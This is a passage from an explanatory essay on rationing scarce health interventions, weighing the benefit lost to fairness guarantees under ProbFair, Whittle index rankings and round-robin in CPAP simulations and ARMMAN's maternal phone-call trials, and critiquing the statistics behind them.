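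Their medical example is support for people with obstructive sleep apnea, whose upper airway repeatedly closes while they sleep. The usual treatment is continuous positive airway pressure (CPAP), in which a machine blows air through a mask to hold the airway open. According to *Early prediction of longitudinal treatment adherence in obstructive sleep apnea*, the benefit depends directly on how long patients use the machine each night, and many complain of a dry throat, an irritated nose or claustrophobia. Remote monitoring and phone calls can help them keep using it. In the model, this support is the scarce treatment, and a patient is in the good state on nights when they use the machine for long enough.

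### A fixed chance for every patient

ProbFair gives patient $i$ the same probability of treatment, $p_i$, in every period. Each patient's probability must lie between a floor $\ell$ and a ceiling $u$ set by the clinic, and the probabilities must add up to $k$, the number of treatments available per period. Within these limits, the algorithm searches for the probabilities that maximize the total time patients spend in the good state.

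To do this it needs to know how much good time a patient gets from any given $p$. Two chances matter: $R$, the chance that a patient in the bad state recovers by the next period, and $L$, the chance that a patient in the good state lapses. Each is an average over treated and untreated periods:

$$R(p) = (1-p)\,P^0_{0,1} + p\,P^1_{0,1}$$

$$L(p) = 1 - (1-p)\,P^0_{1,1} - p\,P^1_{1,1}$$

Over a long time, recoveries and lapses must balance. If the patient spends a share $x$ of the time in the good state, then $xL = (1-x)R$, and solving for $x$ gives

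$$f(p) = \frac{R(p)}{R(p) + L(p)}$$

A patient who recovers with probability 30% and lapses with probability 20% spends 60% of the time in the good state. ProbFair chooses the $p_i$ that maximize the sum of $f_i(p_i)$ over all patients, subject to the floor, the ceiling and the budget.

Nothing in this formula depends on how the patient is doing today, so ProbFair's probabilities, unlike Whittle scores, stay the same throughout.

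### Two patients and one treatment

Two new invented patients show what different rules cost. The clinic can treat one of them per period.

| | Chance of recovering, untreated → treated | Chance of staying well, untreated → treated |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 10% → 60% | 60% → 90% |
| Patient B | 30% → 40% | 70% → 80% |

The formula gives $f(p) = (0.1 + 0.5p)/(0.5 + 0.2p)$ for patient A and $f(p) = 0.5 + p/6$ for patient B. Without treatment, A is well 20% of the time and B 50%, so on average 0.700 patients are well. Always treating A raises the average to 1.357.

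No other rule can do better, even one that tracks both patients' states. Moving a single treatment from A to B would give B about 0.17 extra good periods, counting the later ones it leads to, but A would lose at least 0.43.

The share of benefit kept compares any other rule with this maximum. It is the rule's gain over no treatment, divided by the gain of the benefit-maximizing rule:

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{H_{\text{rule}} - H_{\text{none}}}{H_{\text{max}} - H_{\text{none}}}$$

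Here $H$ is the average number of patients in the good state.

| Rule | A well | B well | Together | Share of benefit kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0% |
| Always treat A | 0.857 | 0.500 | 1.357 | 100% |
| Coin flip each period | 0.583 | 0.583 | 1.167 | 71% |
| Strict alternation | 0.606 | 0.583 | 1.189 | 74% |
| One-in-five chance for B | 0.758 | 0.533 | 1.291 | 90% |

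Alternation gives each patient as many treatments as the coin flip does, but A does better under alternation. The coin sometimes gives A two treatments in a row, and the second often comes when A is already well, so it adds only 30 percentage points instead of 50. Alternation spaces A's treatments out. B's treatments add 10 points whatever state B is in, so their timing doesn't matter.

The last row shows ProbFair with a floor of 0.2. It loses only a tenth of the benefit but does little for B, whose time in the good state rises from 50% to 53%, or one extra good day a month. A loses three times as much time in the good state as B gains.

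These percentages are shares of the health that treatment adds, and total health falls by much less. Alternation keeps 74% of the gain from treatment, but the two patients together still spend 88% as much time well as they would if A got every treatment.

### How ProbFair divides the treatments

Trying every split is easy with two patients, but with a hundred the algorithm needs a faster method. Herlihy and colleagues prove that each patient's curve $f$ is either concave, so each extra bit of treatment adds no more than the last, or strictly convex, so each extra bit adds more than the last.

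Their second derivative gives a simple test for the shape of a patient's curve. The curve is concave if treatment adds at least as much to the chance of recovering ($d_0$) as to the chance of staying well ($d_1$), and strictly convex if $d_0 < d_1$. A's curve is concave, since treatment adds 50 points to the chance of recovering and 30 to the chance of staying well. B's curve is a straight line, which counts as concave.

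A patient is convex if support mainly prevents lapses and does less once the patient has lapsed. Occasional calls are inefficient for such a patient because many come after a lapse, while constant calls can keep the patient well for long stretches.

The algorithm splits the patients into these two groups and tries different ways of dividing the $k$ treatments between them, in small steps. For each division it does the following:

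- **Concave patients.** It spreads their treatments until moving a little probability from one patient to another would no longer help. Patients who gain least stay at the floor.
- **Convex patients.** It puts as many as it can at the ceiling and leaves the rest at the floor, with at most one patient in between. If two patients were in between, shifting a little probability from one to the other in the right direction would always increase the total.

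The algorithm then keeps the division with the most good time overall. Suppose 50 convex patients share 10 treatments per period, with a floor of 0.1 and a ceiling of 1. The algorithm puts 5 patients at the ceiling, 44 at the floor and one at 0.6, which adds up to 10. It chooses the 5 who gain most when moved from the floor to the ceiling.

A minimum guarantee can therefore leave allocation very unequal. In this example, 5 patients get a call every day and 44 get one every ten days on average. When Herlihy and colleagues raised the proportion of convex patients in their simulations, ProbFair's allocations became more like those of the Whittle rule. A clinic that wanted a more equal allocation could lower the ceiling, but this would further reduce the health benefit.

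The last step turns probabilities into a list of people to call. If the clinic drew a random number for each patient separately, it would select 20 people on average, but often too many or too few. With 100 patients at 20% each, it would miss 20 by more than four about one day in four. ProbFair instead uses dependent rounding, a method published in 2001 by the computer scientist Aravind Srinivasan, who also helped design ProbFair. Suppose three patients have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and there is one treatment. The method first draws between the first two patients at odds of 5 to 3, and the one chosen takes on their combined probability of 0.8. It then draws between that patient and the third at odds of 8 to 2. Exactly one patient gets treatment, and each patient's chance of getting it equals their original probability.

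Herlihy and colleagues prove that, with enough computing time, ProbFair comes as close as the clinic likes to the best rule with fixed probabilities. The proof does not show how ProbFair compares with rules that respond to how patients are doing.

### Why the guarantee is a chance and not a date

Most patients would probably rather be promised at least one call a week than at least a 14% chance of a call each day. Herlihy and colleagues wanted to offer the first kind of guarantee but found that it conflicts with the Whittle method.

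That method scores each patient separately, but meeting a weekly guarantee also depends on the other patients' scores, because someone who has waited six days must be among the top 20 on the seventh.

Raising a patient's score as the deadline approaches does not guarantee that every patient gets a call in time. Herlihy and colleagues considered doing this by increasing the reward for treating the patient or by withholding, until the patient has had a call, the subsidy for waiting. Either works for one patient in isolation. But if 30 patients reach their deadline on the same day and there are only 20 places, 10 miss their call even though all 30 scores have risen. To prevent this, the clinic would have to plan for all the patients together, which is the enormous calculation that the Whittle method was meant to avoid.

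They also tried writing the problem as an integer program, a standard form in which software chooses the best combination of yes-or-no decisions. The constraints were unusually easy to handle, but the value of each treatment was hard to calculate because it depends on the patient's condition at the time, which depends on every earlier decision. The number of possible histories doubles with each period, so 180 periods produce far too many to compute.

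This leaves two practical options. One is to relax the promise, as ProbFair does. The other is to keep the promise and give up the proof that the rule is close to the best possible. Earlier researchers took the second option, using a simple heuristic that reserves enough places in each time window for everyone to get one call and gives the rest to the patients with the highest Whittle scores. *Restless Bandits with Individual Penalty Constraints* (2026) is a later attempt to find near-optimal scores when each patient has a constraint.

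### One hundred artificial patients

The main experiment simulated 100 patients over 180 periods, with 20 treatments per period. Herlihy and colleagues generated the patients' transition probabilities at random. They required only that treatment always help and that patients who are well be more likely than others to be well in the next period. They ran each rule 100 times and averaged the results.

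The simulations compared ProbFair with three heuristics at matching guarantees. A floor of 0.056 gives a patient at least 10 treatments on average over the 180 periods, the same number as one guaranteed treatment in every 18 periods. Floors of 0.1 and 0.167 match one treatment in every 10 periods and one in every 6. The heuristics put the reserved places at the beginning of each window, at the end, or at random points within it. Random placement did best every time, perhaps because the other two reserve every place for five periods in a row, during which the patients who gain most can get only one treatment each.

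| Rule | Share of benefit kept | Distance from round-robin |
|---|---|---|
| Whittle index rule | 100% | 100 |
| ProbFair, floor 0.056 | 89% | 82 |
| Best heuristic, one treatment in 18 periods | 91% | 74 |
| ProbFair, floor 0.1 | 81% | 60 |
| Best heuristic, one in 10 | 82% | 53 |
| ProbFair, floor 0.167 | 66% | 24 |
| Best heuristic, one in 6 | 65% | 20 |
| Round-robin | 57% | 0 |
| Random choice | 50% | 10 |
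| No treatment | 0% | 73 |

Round-robin loses 43% of the benefit, which supports the claim that falling back on equal turns could make a program much less effective. Random choice loses even more, probably because it sometimes treats the same person twice in quick succession and then leaves a long gap, as with patient A.

A minimum guarantee loses more of the benefit as it takes up more of the capacity. With 100 patients and 20 treatments, guaranteeing each patient a treatment probability of at least 0.056 takes up 28% of the treatments and loses 11% of the benefit. A floor of 0.1 takes up half the treatments and loses 19%, and a floor of 0.167 takes up 83% and loses 34%. At 0.2, ProbFair becomes random choice and loses 50%. Raising the floor from 0.167 to 0.2 thus loses another 16 points, almost as much as the entire 0.1 floor, because the treatments the guarantee leaves over go first to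 the patients who gain most.

A clinic that prefers equal turns could recover some of the lost benefit while still treating everyone. Round-robin treats every patient once in five periods and keeps 57% of the benefit. The best heuristic at the strictest setting treats every patient at least once in six periods and keeps 65%, because it gives the places it frees to the patients who gain most and chooses whom to treat first within each window.

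At the two lower floors, the best heuristic keeps slightly more of the benefit than ProbFair, spreads treatments more evenly and guarantees every patient a treatment in each window rather than a chance of one. ProbFair leads only at the strictest floor, by less than a percentage point. Herlihy and colleagues reasonably call it "competitive" with the heuristics. Its advantage over them is the mathematical proof.

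ProbFair loses some of the benefit because it doesn't respond to patients' current condition. With the floor set to zero and the ceiling to one, there is no minimum guarantee, and ProbFair keeps 97.4% of the benefit. Ignoring patients' condition therefore accounts for about 2.6 percentage points of the loss, and the guarantee accounts for most of the loss at the higher floors.

They also compared ProbFair with a version of the Whittle rule that encourages more even allocation but has no minimum guarantee. This version kept 85% of the benefit and scored 96 for distance from round-robin, so it gave up 15% of the benefit for almost no increase in equality.

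### Measuring fairness by distance from round-robin

The right-hand column of the table uses the earth mover's distance, a measure of how much work it takes to turn one distribution into another. The name comes from the picture of moving piles of earth. In this experiment there are 3,600 treatments, and round-robin gives each patient 36 of them. If $n_i$ is the number that patient $i$ receives under some other rule, the distance amounts to

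$$D = \sum_i |\,n_i - 36\,|$$

Herlihy and colleagues express this distance as a percentage of the Whittle rule's distance, so the Whittle rule scores 100 and round-robin scores 0.

This is a reasonable way to see how far a rule concentrates treatment on a few people, but it measures resemblance to round-robin more than fairness. Treating nobody treats everyone identically, yet it scores only 73, which is still better than ProbFair at its lowest floor. Random choice scores only 10, although every patient has the same chance of treatment. The measure also ignores when treatments happen, so a patient who received 36 treatments in a row and then nothing for five months would count as having a perfectly equal share.

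It has no place for need either, so a rule that deliberately gave the sickest patients more help would score as less fair.

### How stable the figures are

The published margins of error are only about 0.3 percentage points either way. However, they come from repeated runs with the same group of simulated patients, so they account for chance in who recovers but not for differences between groups of patients.

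Those differences could matter more. On a 2022 poster, Herlihy and colleagues reported an earlier version of the experiment in which round-robin kept 63% of the benefit and random choice 55%. ProbFair kept 88%, 82% and 68% at the three floors, and the best heuristic beat it at all three, with 92%, 84% and 71%. The overall pattern is the same, but on the poster round-robin loses six points less of the benefit than in the later version, and ProbFair doesn't have its later narrow lead at the strictest floor.

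The loss from equal turns also depends on how much patients differ in what they gain. If they all had the same transition probabilities, taking turns would lose little. Random generation can produce patients who differ a great deal, and the amount of variation is not based on a real clinic.

The scarcity of treatment places probably matters too. In their model of treatment adherence, Niño-Mora and Pellitero García compared the Whittle rule with a ranking that considers only the immediate gain. With two types of patient, the Whittle rule's total reward was about 5% higher when the clinic could treat 20% of patients at a time, and 19% higher when it could treat only 5%. Neither rule gives equal turns, so this is only indirect evidence, but it suggests that results for 20 places per 100 patients may not hold for a much smaller program.

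The 100% mark is the result of one version of the Whittle rule, and a better result may be possible. The proof that this version is near-optimal covers only patients for whom treatment becomes worthwhile once the probability that they are well falls low enough. Herlihy and colleagues wrote in a workshop paper that they knew of no algorithm for patients with the opposite pattern. If the true maximum is higher, every rule in the table achieves a somewhat smaller share of it than the table shows.

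### The sleep apnea patients

The second set of patients is closer to medicine and is based on a model that Yuncheol Kang and colleagues built in 2013 and 2016 from records of how patients used their CPAP machines. They found one group of patients who use the machine for more than four hours a night without help, apart from an occasional missed night, and another group who do not. Kang's model had three states based on hours of use. Herlihy and colleagues reduced these to two by counting a night as good if the patient used the machine for at least four hours.

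They then assumed that support has a modest effect, a factor of 1.1, to represent phone support and remote monitoring. A review of trials found that such help adds about 0.7 hours of use a night, with a margin of error of 0.35 hours. They also added random variation so that patients within a group would differ. For the group that struggles with the machine, the variation could only make regular use less likely.

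They created ten groups of 100 patients with different proportions of these struggling patients, and again simulated 20 treatments per night for 180 nights. On average, ProbFair kept 79.8% of the benefit, and its distance from round-robin was 60. In a second test, with ten groups of purely artificial patients, the averages were 80.7% and 59. Total good nights fell as the proportion of struggling patients rose, because they needed more help and the number of treatments stayed the same. ProbFair still kept about the same share of the benefit.

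This stability is the best evidence that the loss from a guarantee does not depend on one favorable set of numbers. The result still comes from a simulation, however. Real patients supplied the patterns of machine use, but nobody phoned them, and the researchers chose the size of the effect. The 57% figure for round-robin comes from the main experiment, which used artificial patients, and may not apply to people with sleep apnea.

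The four-hour cut-off makes the health gain harder to interpret. *Identifying longitudinal patterns of CPAP treatment in OSA using growth mixture modeling* gives the common standard for good adherence as four hours a night on 70% of days, which only 46% of patients met in the first study to monitor machines electronically. Critics say a single cut-off hides differences in how people use the machine. The simulation records no gain for a patient who goes from one hour a night to three and a half, although longer use brings more benefit. A rule could therefore score badly while helping many such patients.

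### From the simulation to a clinic

Every rule that ranks patients in the experiment uses the exact probabilities that each patient will recover or lapse, with and without treatment. Herlihy and colleagues say that these probabilities are unlikely to be known exactly in practice, and their workshop paper lists unknown probabilities as a problem for future work. Researchers had to estimate such probabilities for a field trial of phone calls to mothers in India.

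Round-robin uses no estimates, so it loses nothing when they are wrong. If the clinic in the two-patient example confused A with B and gave B every treatment, it would keep only 25% of the benefit, while alternating would still keep 74%. If it picked the wrong patient more than about a third of the time, alternating would do better on average. The one-in-five guarantee keeps 46% when the clinic mixes up the two patients, so a guarantee can protect against bad estimates, apart from any concern for fairness. For any clinic whose estimates are poor, the simulation probably overstates the benefit lost under round-robin.

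The guarantee also does not ensure that every patient is treated within a given time, because ProbFair makes a fresh draw in each period. A patient with a 10% chance per period has a probability of $0.9^{30}$, or about 4%, of getting nothing in 30 periods. If draws were daily and 80 of the 100 patients were at this floor, three or four of them would typically go a month without treatment. At a floor of 0.056, the probability rises to 18%. A nurse who objects to leaving patients out may still object, even though each patient had a chance of treatment every day.

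Without clinicians, these experiments cannot show which floor would make a rule acceptable, but they can show how much acceptance would have to improve for the guarantee to pay for itself in health. If round-robin keeps 57% of the benefit and clinicians never abandon the guaranteed rule, the formula in the first section gives these thresholds:

| Floor | Share of benefit kept | Guarantee produces more health if clinicians would abandon the Whittle rule more than |
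|---|---|---|
| 0.056 | 89% | 26% of the time |
| 0.1 | 81% | 45% of the time |
| 0.167 | 66% | 79% of the time |

The figures on the 2022 poster give higher thresholds: 31%, 50% and 86%. A small guarantee is therefore likely to be worthwhile if clinicians would otherwise depart from the ranking about a third of the time, while a large one makes sense on health grounds only if they would hardly ever follow it. Someone who values equal access for its own sake could reasonably accept a larger guarantee than health grounds alone would justify.

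Clinicians might also object to ProbFair because its probabilities never change with a patient's condition. It can assign a nurse to call someone who is doing well on a day when she knows that another patient has just stopped using the machine. This worsens the results only slightly in the simulation. But the clinicians who rationed dialysis paid close attention to urgency, and they might find a rule that doesn't account for it harder to accept than one that leaves some patients out.

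## Phone calls to mothers in India: round-robin tested in a field trial

In 2021 researchers working with ARMMAN, an Indian nonprofit for maternal and child health, compared round-robin with a Whittle index ranking on real people instead of simulated patients. They therefore had to estimate each person's chances of recovering or lapsing.

ARMMAN runs a free program called mMitra for pregnant women and new mothers, most of whom live below the international poverty line. Each woman gets a weekly recorded phone message in her preferred language, from enrollment until her child is a year old. The messages last a minute or two and match the stage of her pregnancy or the age of her baby. Many women stop listening, and *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 22% drop out within three months.

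A live call from a health worker can get a woman listening to the messages again. The worker explains why the messages matter, deals with complaints and encourages her to keep listening. Staff can make only a few hundred of these calls a week for many thousands of women, so the calls are the scarce treatment. Prediction models can flag women who are likely to stop listening, but *Selective Intervention Planning using Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021), which describes an earlier stage of the project, notes that staff often could not call everyone flagged.

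Nonprofits commonly deal with this by calling people in a fixed order. Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2021) write in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* that they do so because a fixed order is easy to follow, reaches a cross-section of people, and lets staff make more or fewer calls from week to week. This round-robin method was therefore a realistic alternative here, though it mostly was not for the clinicians rationing dialysis. Convenience explains its use better than a belief in equal treatment does.

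### Estimating what a call would do

A woman is "engaged" in a given week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and "disengaged" otherwise. To compute her Whittle index, the system needs her chance of being engaged next week for each current state, with and without a call.

The chances without a call are fairly easy to estimate, since every week without one adds an observation. The chances with a call are much harder, because staff have never called most women and have called the others only once or twice. Mate, Madaan and colleagues got around this by pooling data from similar women:

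1. They took the records of 4,238 women who had enrolled between May and July 2020 and estimated each woman's chances without a call.
2. They sorted the women into 40 clusters with similar chances.
3. Within each cluster, they combined the records of everyone who had received a call to estimate what a call does. A few clusters had too few calls, so the researchers filled the gaps with a rule of thumb.
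4. They trained a model to guess a new woman's cluster from her registration details, such as age, education, income and stage of pregnancy.
5. They computed a Whittle index for each cluster in each state, which makes only 80 possible scores. Every week the system looks up each woman's score and lists those with the highest.

Using more clusters makes the women in each cluster more alike but leaves fewer calls per cluster to learn from. The method assumes that women who behave alike without calls respond alike to calls, and that registration details predict which cluster a woman belongs to.

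### The 2021 trial

The trial covered 23,003 women who enrolled in February and March 2021. The researchers divided them at random into three groups. ARMMAN staff called women in the first group only if they asked for a call. In the second, staff called women in order of enrollment, and in the third they called the women with the highest Whittle indices. Staff made an average of 225 calls a week to each of the last two groups for seven weeks, without knowing which group a woman was in. All the women kept receiving the recorded messages.

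The researchers measured the fall in engagement by subtracting the number of engaged women each week from the number at the start, then adding up the weekly differences. A woman who stopped listening in week 3 and never came back would count as five "engagement drops" by the end of week 7.

| | No calls | Round-robin | Whittle ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 7,667 | 7,668 | 7,668 |
| Engaged at the start | 3,661 | 3,647 | 3,571 |
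| Engagement drops over seven weeks | 1,944 | 1,843 | 1,322 |
| Drops prevented | – | 101 | 622 |
| Share of benefit kept | 0% | 16% | 100% |

Ten calls prevented about four drops when the ranking determined which mothers to call, but fewer than one when mothers were called in order of enrollment. Round-robin kept about 16% of the ranking's benefit, far less than the 57% it kept in the breathing-therapy simulation.

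Over the seven weeks, the ranking and round-robin each reached about a fifth of its group. The two rules shared out calls about equally unevenly and differed only in whom they chose, so this loss did not come from spreading calls more widely. In the simulations the ranking could give a few women all the calls, but in the trial it could not, because ARMMAN did not want staff to call the same woman again within a set number of weeks. At 225 calls a week, round-robin would have needed 34 weeks to give everyone a turn, so most women in its group never had one.

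In the first week, all the ranking's calls went to disengaged women, compared with 64% of round-robin's. A call to a woman who is already listening helps only if she would otherwise have lapsed later. The ranking was also selective among disengaged women, drawing its first-week list from only four clusters, while round-robin's list covered 20. Of the disengaged women called that week, 31.2% were engaged by week 7 under the ranking and 13.7% under round-robin. Per 100 first-week calls, about 31 women re-engaged under the ranking and 9 under round-robin.

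Some of those women would have started listening again without a call. The ranking favored clusters in which women were likely to be engaged after a call, and the trial report does not show how similar women fared without one. The gap between 31 and 9 is therefore better evidence of how the ranking chose women than of what the calls achieved.

### How far to trust the 16%

The evidence that the ranking works better than no calls is fairly weak (p = 0.044), and the evidence that it works better than round-robin is weaker (p = 0.098). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two options worked equally well, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The trial found no clear sign that round-robin worked better than no calls (p = 0.740).

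These p-values imply a margin of error of roughly 620 drops either way on each comparison. Round-robin calls may have prevented as many as 720 drops or led to as many as 520 more than without calls. The 16% is a ratio of two very uncertain numbers, so the true share could be close to zero or close to 100%.

The paper gives the difference between the ranking and round-robin as −0.0068 drops per woman, which is probably a misprint for −0.068. The 2026 review repeats the smaller figure. Compared with no calls, the paper estimates an effect of −0.0819 for the ranking and −0.0137 for round-robin, a difference of about −0.068. The raw counts also fit the larger figure, since 521 fewer drops among 7,668 women is 0.068 each. The p-value fits it too, because an effect of −0.0068 would produce that p-value only if this comparison were ten times as precise as the other two, and the groups are the same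 size.

*Improved Policy Evaluation for Randomized Trials of Algorithmic Resource Allocation* (Mate, Wilder and colleagues, 2023) explains why a trial with 23,000 participants is so imprecise. Most people get the same treatment whichever rule is in force, and in this trial about four women in five got no call under either rule. Their engagement still varies by chance, which adds noise without adding information about the rules. The paper proposes removing some of this noise by finding people in different groups who could have swapped places without changing who was treated, then averaging the results over all such swaps. In the paper's experiments, this reduced the error by up to about 70%.

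The starting levels pose a more serious problem. By chance, the ranking's group began with 90 fewer engaged women than the group without calls. Mate, Madaan and colleagues allowed for such differences by measuring each group's fall from its own starting level. But 90 women over seven weeks comes to 630 drops, almost exactly the 622 that the ranking was credited with preventing. Round-robin's group began 14 women lower, which comes to 98 drops, and it was credited with preventing 101. If the calculation used the starting counts in the table, all three groups had nearly the same total number of engaged weeks, between 23,675 and 23,686.

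The ranking may still have achieved something. If the women in its group were less inclined to listen, the calls brought them level with the others, and the correction is right. But if the gap was partly a fluctuation in a single week's data, some of it would have closed without any calls. The truth is probably in between, because engagement is fairly persistent but not perfectly so. Most of the disengaged women whom round-robin called in the first week were still disengaged in the seventh, but not all, so 622 is probably too high.

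### Weaker results in later tests

Later field tests varied widely. *Decision-Focused Evaluation* (Verma, Verma and colleagues, 2023) reports two that used the same general method with newer training data. (It also gives 125 calls a week for the 2021 trial, but only 225 fits the statement that a fifth of each called group received a call.) The 2026 review describes another trial, which compared two ways of training the model.

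| Test | Women | Calls a week in each called group | Result compared with no calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 23,003 | 225 | Ranking 32% fewer drops, round-robin 5% fewer |
| January 2022 | 44,000 | 250 | No significant gain from the ranking |
| May 2022 | 15,000 | 175 | No significant gain from the ranking |
| Comparison of training methods | 9,000 | 300 | 31% fewer drops with one method, 10% with the other |

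Verma, Verma and colleagues investigated why the ranking had stopped working. They first suspected inaccurate predictions, but the predicted chances were most accurate in May 2022, when the ranking did much worse than in 2021. So they examined the order of the list. For each week's top 200 women, they used later behavior to work out where each woman should have ranked, then measured how far the list was from that order.

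A list in random order would misplace these women by about half its length on average. The April 2021 list misplaced them by 43.6% of its length, which is clearly better than random. The January and May 2022 lists misplaced them by 49.5% and 48.6%, which is hardly better than random. The "correct" positions are estimates, because more than 80% of the women never received a call, but the order of the three results matches how well the ranking performed in the field.

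A model can predict well on average and still produce a poor list, because only the women ranked highest get calls. A small error near the cut-off can send a call to the wrong person, while an error about a woman far down the list has no effect. The usual two-stage method trains a model to predict each woman's chances accurately and then computes the ranking. Decision-focused learning tries to fix the problem with the list by training the model to produce the ranking that, judging by past records, would have led to the most engagement.

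The trial assigned 3,000 women to each method and another 3,000 to a group that received no calls. The group without calls had 1,765 engagement drops during the trial. The decision-focused group had 560 fewer, and the two-stage group had 181 fewer. (The review's text describes the 560 as the reduction relative to the two-stage group, but its percentages show that it is the reduction relative to no calls.) The two-stage ranking therefore achieved only about a third of the decision-focused ranking's benefit. A program can lose most of the available benefit by training its model badly, even if everyone follows the ranking.

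### When a fixed order costs little

None of the later field tests had a round-robin group, so the 2021 trial is still the only direct comparison. *Limited Resource Allocation in a Non-Markovian World* (Danassis, Verma and colleagues, 2023) made an indirect one by simulating different rules on the records of 2,252 ARMMAN participants, with about 45 calls a week. Where a rule selected different women from those staff had called, a forecasting model estimated what might have happened.

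Round-robin did about as well as random choice, which can still help if most calls do some good. Danassis and colleagues' new rule uses up to eight weeks of a woman's history instead of only her current state. It prevented 90.8% more drops than the Whittle ranking and 133.9% more than round-robin. Round-robin therefore kept about 82% of the Whittle ranking's benefit and 43% of the new rule's. These figures do not support the researchers' conclusion that round-robin would bring all the cost of calling without any benefit.

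The 82% and the 16% from the trial can both be right, because the cost of round-robin depends on how good the ranking is. Let $\mu$ be the average gain from a call to a typical woman and $T$ the average gain from a call on the best possible list. Let $q$ measure the quality of the ranking, from 0 for a random list to 1 for a perfect one. Round-robin then keeps roughly

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{\mu}{\mu + q\,(T - \mu)}$$

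Suppose ten typical calls prevent one drop and the ten best calls prevent four. Round-robin then keeps 25% of the benefit of a perfect ranking, 40% of the benefit of a ranking halfway between random and perfect, and 77% of the benefit of a ranking only a tenth of the way from random to perfect ($q = 0.1$). If the ranking is no better than random, as was nearly the case in January 2022, going back to a fixed order loses no benefit.

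The value of a minimum guarantee depends on how much of the benefit round-robin keeps. If round-robin keeps 16%, a guarantee that keeps 89%, as the smallest one did in the breathing-therapy simulation, produces more health when staff would otherwise abandon the ranking for round-robin more than 13% of the time. If round-robin keeps 82%, that threshold rises to 61%.

A good ranking may not need very precise estimates. *Good Allocations from Bad Estimates* (Casacuberta and Hardt, 2026) studies a program that can treat only some of $M$ groups of people and wants to come within a fraction $\epsilon$ of the best possible benefit. The standard approach estimates the effect of treatment in every group to within about $\epsilon$, which takes on the order of $M/\epsilon^2$ observations. The paper proves that estimates to within about $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ are usually enough, which takes only about $M/\epsilon$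 observations. With 40 groups and a target of 90% of the maximum, this reduces the number of observations from thousands to hundreds, ignoring constant factors.

Rough estimates are enough to place groups that gain much more or much less than the cut-off. Groups near the cut-off are easier to misplace, but they gain similar amounts, so confusing them reduces the total benefit only slightly. The proof requires that not too many groups are near the cut-off. Casacuberta and Hardt tested the method on data from five real trials, including trials of small school classes, cash grants to very poor households and acupuncture for headaches. The method found nearly the best allocation with even fewer observations than the theory predicted.

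When many groups fall near the cut-off, choosing at random also works well. If half the groups gain 48 points from treatment and the other half gain 52, rough estimates cannot distinguish them, but a random choice still achieves 96% of the maximum gain. A fixed order would do about as well. Where people differ more, equal turns lose more of the possible benefit, but even rough estimates can identify many of those who gain most.

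In 2022, ARMMAN had several thousand women's records and still produced lists close to random. The theorem may not apply to this case, because it assumes estimates that are noisy but not systematically wrong. ARMMAN's system learned from one set of women and used registration details to predict how a later set would behave. If those details don't help predict who responds to a call, or if behavior changes from one year to the next, more records of the same kind won't help much. The theorem also covers a single decision, while ARMMAN has to choose again every week as women start and stop listening.

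### Whether more listening improved health

Engagement matters only if women learn something useful or look after themselves better. In *Beyond Listenership*, Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025) tested whether they did in a trial with 34,453 women. In one half, the researchers used a decision-focused ranking to choose which women to call. In the other half, they recorded which women the ranking would have chosen, but nobody made those calls. Interviewers who did not know which half a woman came from later asked 23 questions about health and the program. About 1,550 women answered.

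The 2026 review highlights three results:

| Question | Without a call | With a call | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking iron pills after delivery | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| Still taking calcium pills after delivery | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Baby's weight at birth | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |

Both publications call all three improvements statistically significant, but the iron result misses the usual threshold of 0.05. If the calls had no effect, about one of the 23 questions would still be expected to have a p-value below 0.05. If the questions were also independent, at least one p-value of 0.008 or lower would turn up about one time in six. The results also come from only the first two of three groups of women. In the third, Dasgupta and colleagues found no significant difference, which they attribute to these women already listening more.

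The comparison may also be biased in favor of the calls. The researchers included women from the half who were called only if they answered the health worker's call, as about 77% did, but could not do the same for the other half. Women who answer calls from a health program may be more likely to take their pills even without a call.

Dasgupta and colleagues interpret the third result as better knowledge of the baby's weight. But nearly all the mothers said they knew it, 99.1% without a call and 99.3% with one. An answer counted as correct only if the baby had weighed at least 2.5 kilograms, so a mother who accurately reported a lower weight was marked wrong. The difference is therefore in how many babies were born at a healthy weight. If the calls caused that difference, it would be a more important finding than better knowledge.

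The trial compared calls with no calls, so none of this is direct evidence about round-robin. It gives some reason to think the calls improve health, but it cannot show how much health would be lost by calling mothers in a fixed order.

### What ARMMAN's staff were asked to accept

ARMMAN put the system into regular use in April 2022 under the name SAHELI, which means "female friend" in Hindi. It had served about 350,000 mothers by 2024. At the start of each week the system produces a list of women to call, and an app divides the list among health workers according to their availability.

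This is clear evidence of adoption. ARMMAN was used to a fixed order and replaced it with a ranking meant to maximize benefit. Herlihy and colleagues had feared the opposite, a retreat to equal turns. But ARMMAN switched only months after a field test had found no significant gain, so the decision is weak evidence of how well the ranking worked.

Adoption does not show that health workers accepted the ranking, and the published reports do not measure whether they thought it was fair. The reports also do not include how often workers skipped a name or called someone who was not on the list. According to the review, SAHELI made health workers more effective and left empathy and counseling to them, but the review includes no survey of the workers or interviews with them. Callers in the 2021 trial could not have objected to a particular rule, because they did not know which rule had put a woman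 on their list.

The health workers also had little to object to in this job. A health worker calling from a list never has to turn anyone away and may never learn who was left off it. Women who were not on the list still received every message and could request a call by ringing ARMMAN and hanging up, which was free. A kidney specialist with one machine and three patients, by contrast, can see who will go without treatment and may see them die.

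ARMMAN adopted the ranking, which is weak evidence against the earlier suggestion that clinicians would resist such rules most for treatments that are easy to share, such as phone calls. But these calls were hard to share, because there were 225 a week for more than 7,000 women, and the fixed order had also left most women without a call.

ARMMAN insisted that staff call each woman only once, in both the health-behavior trial and the deployed system, because it discouraged repeated calls to women whose listening had not changed. Dasgupta and colleagues describe this as more respectful of the women. The limit also prevents a few women from receiving all the calls, so ARMMAN never had to decide whether it would accept a ranking without one.

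## Lotteries for scarce COVID-19 drugs: an equal-chance rule in hospitals

ARMMAN's health workers could call a woman next week if they missed her this week. But a patient in hospital with COVID-19 needs a drug within days, and may have recovered or died by the time a turn came in three weeks. When each patient needs a treatment only once, patients cannot take turns, so the nearest equivalent is to give everyone the same chance of getting it.

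A single lottery draw gives every patient the same chance of treatment, but the winners get a full course and the losers get nothing. Under round-robin, all patients get about the same amount of treatment.

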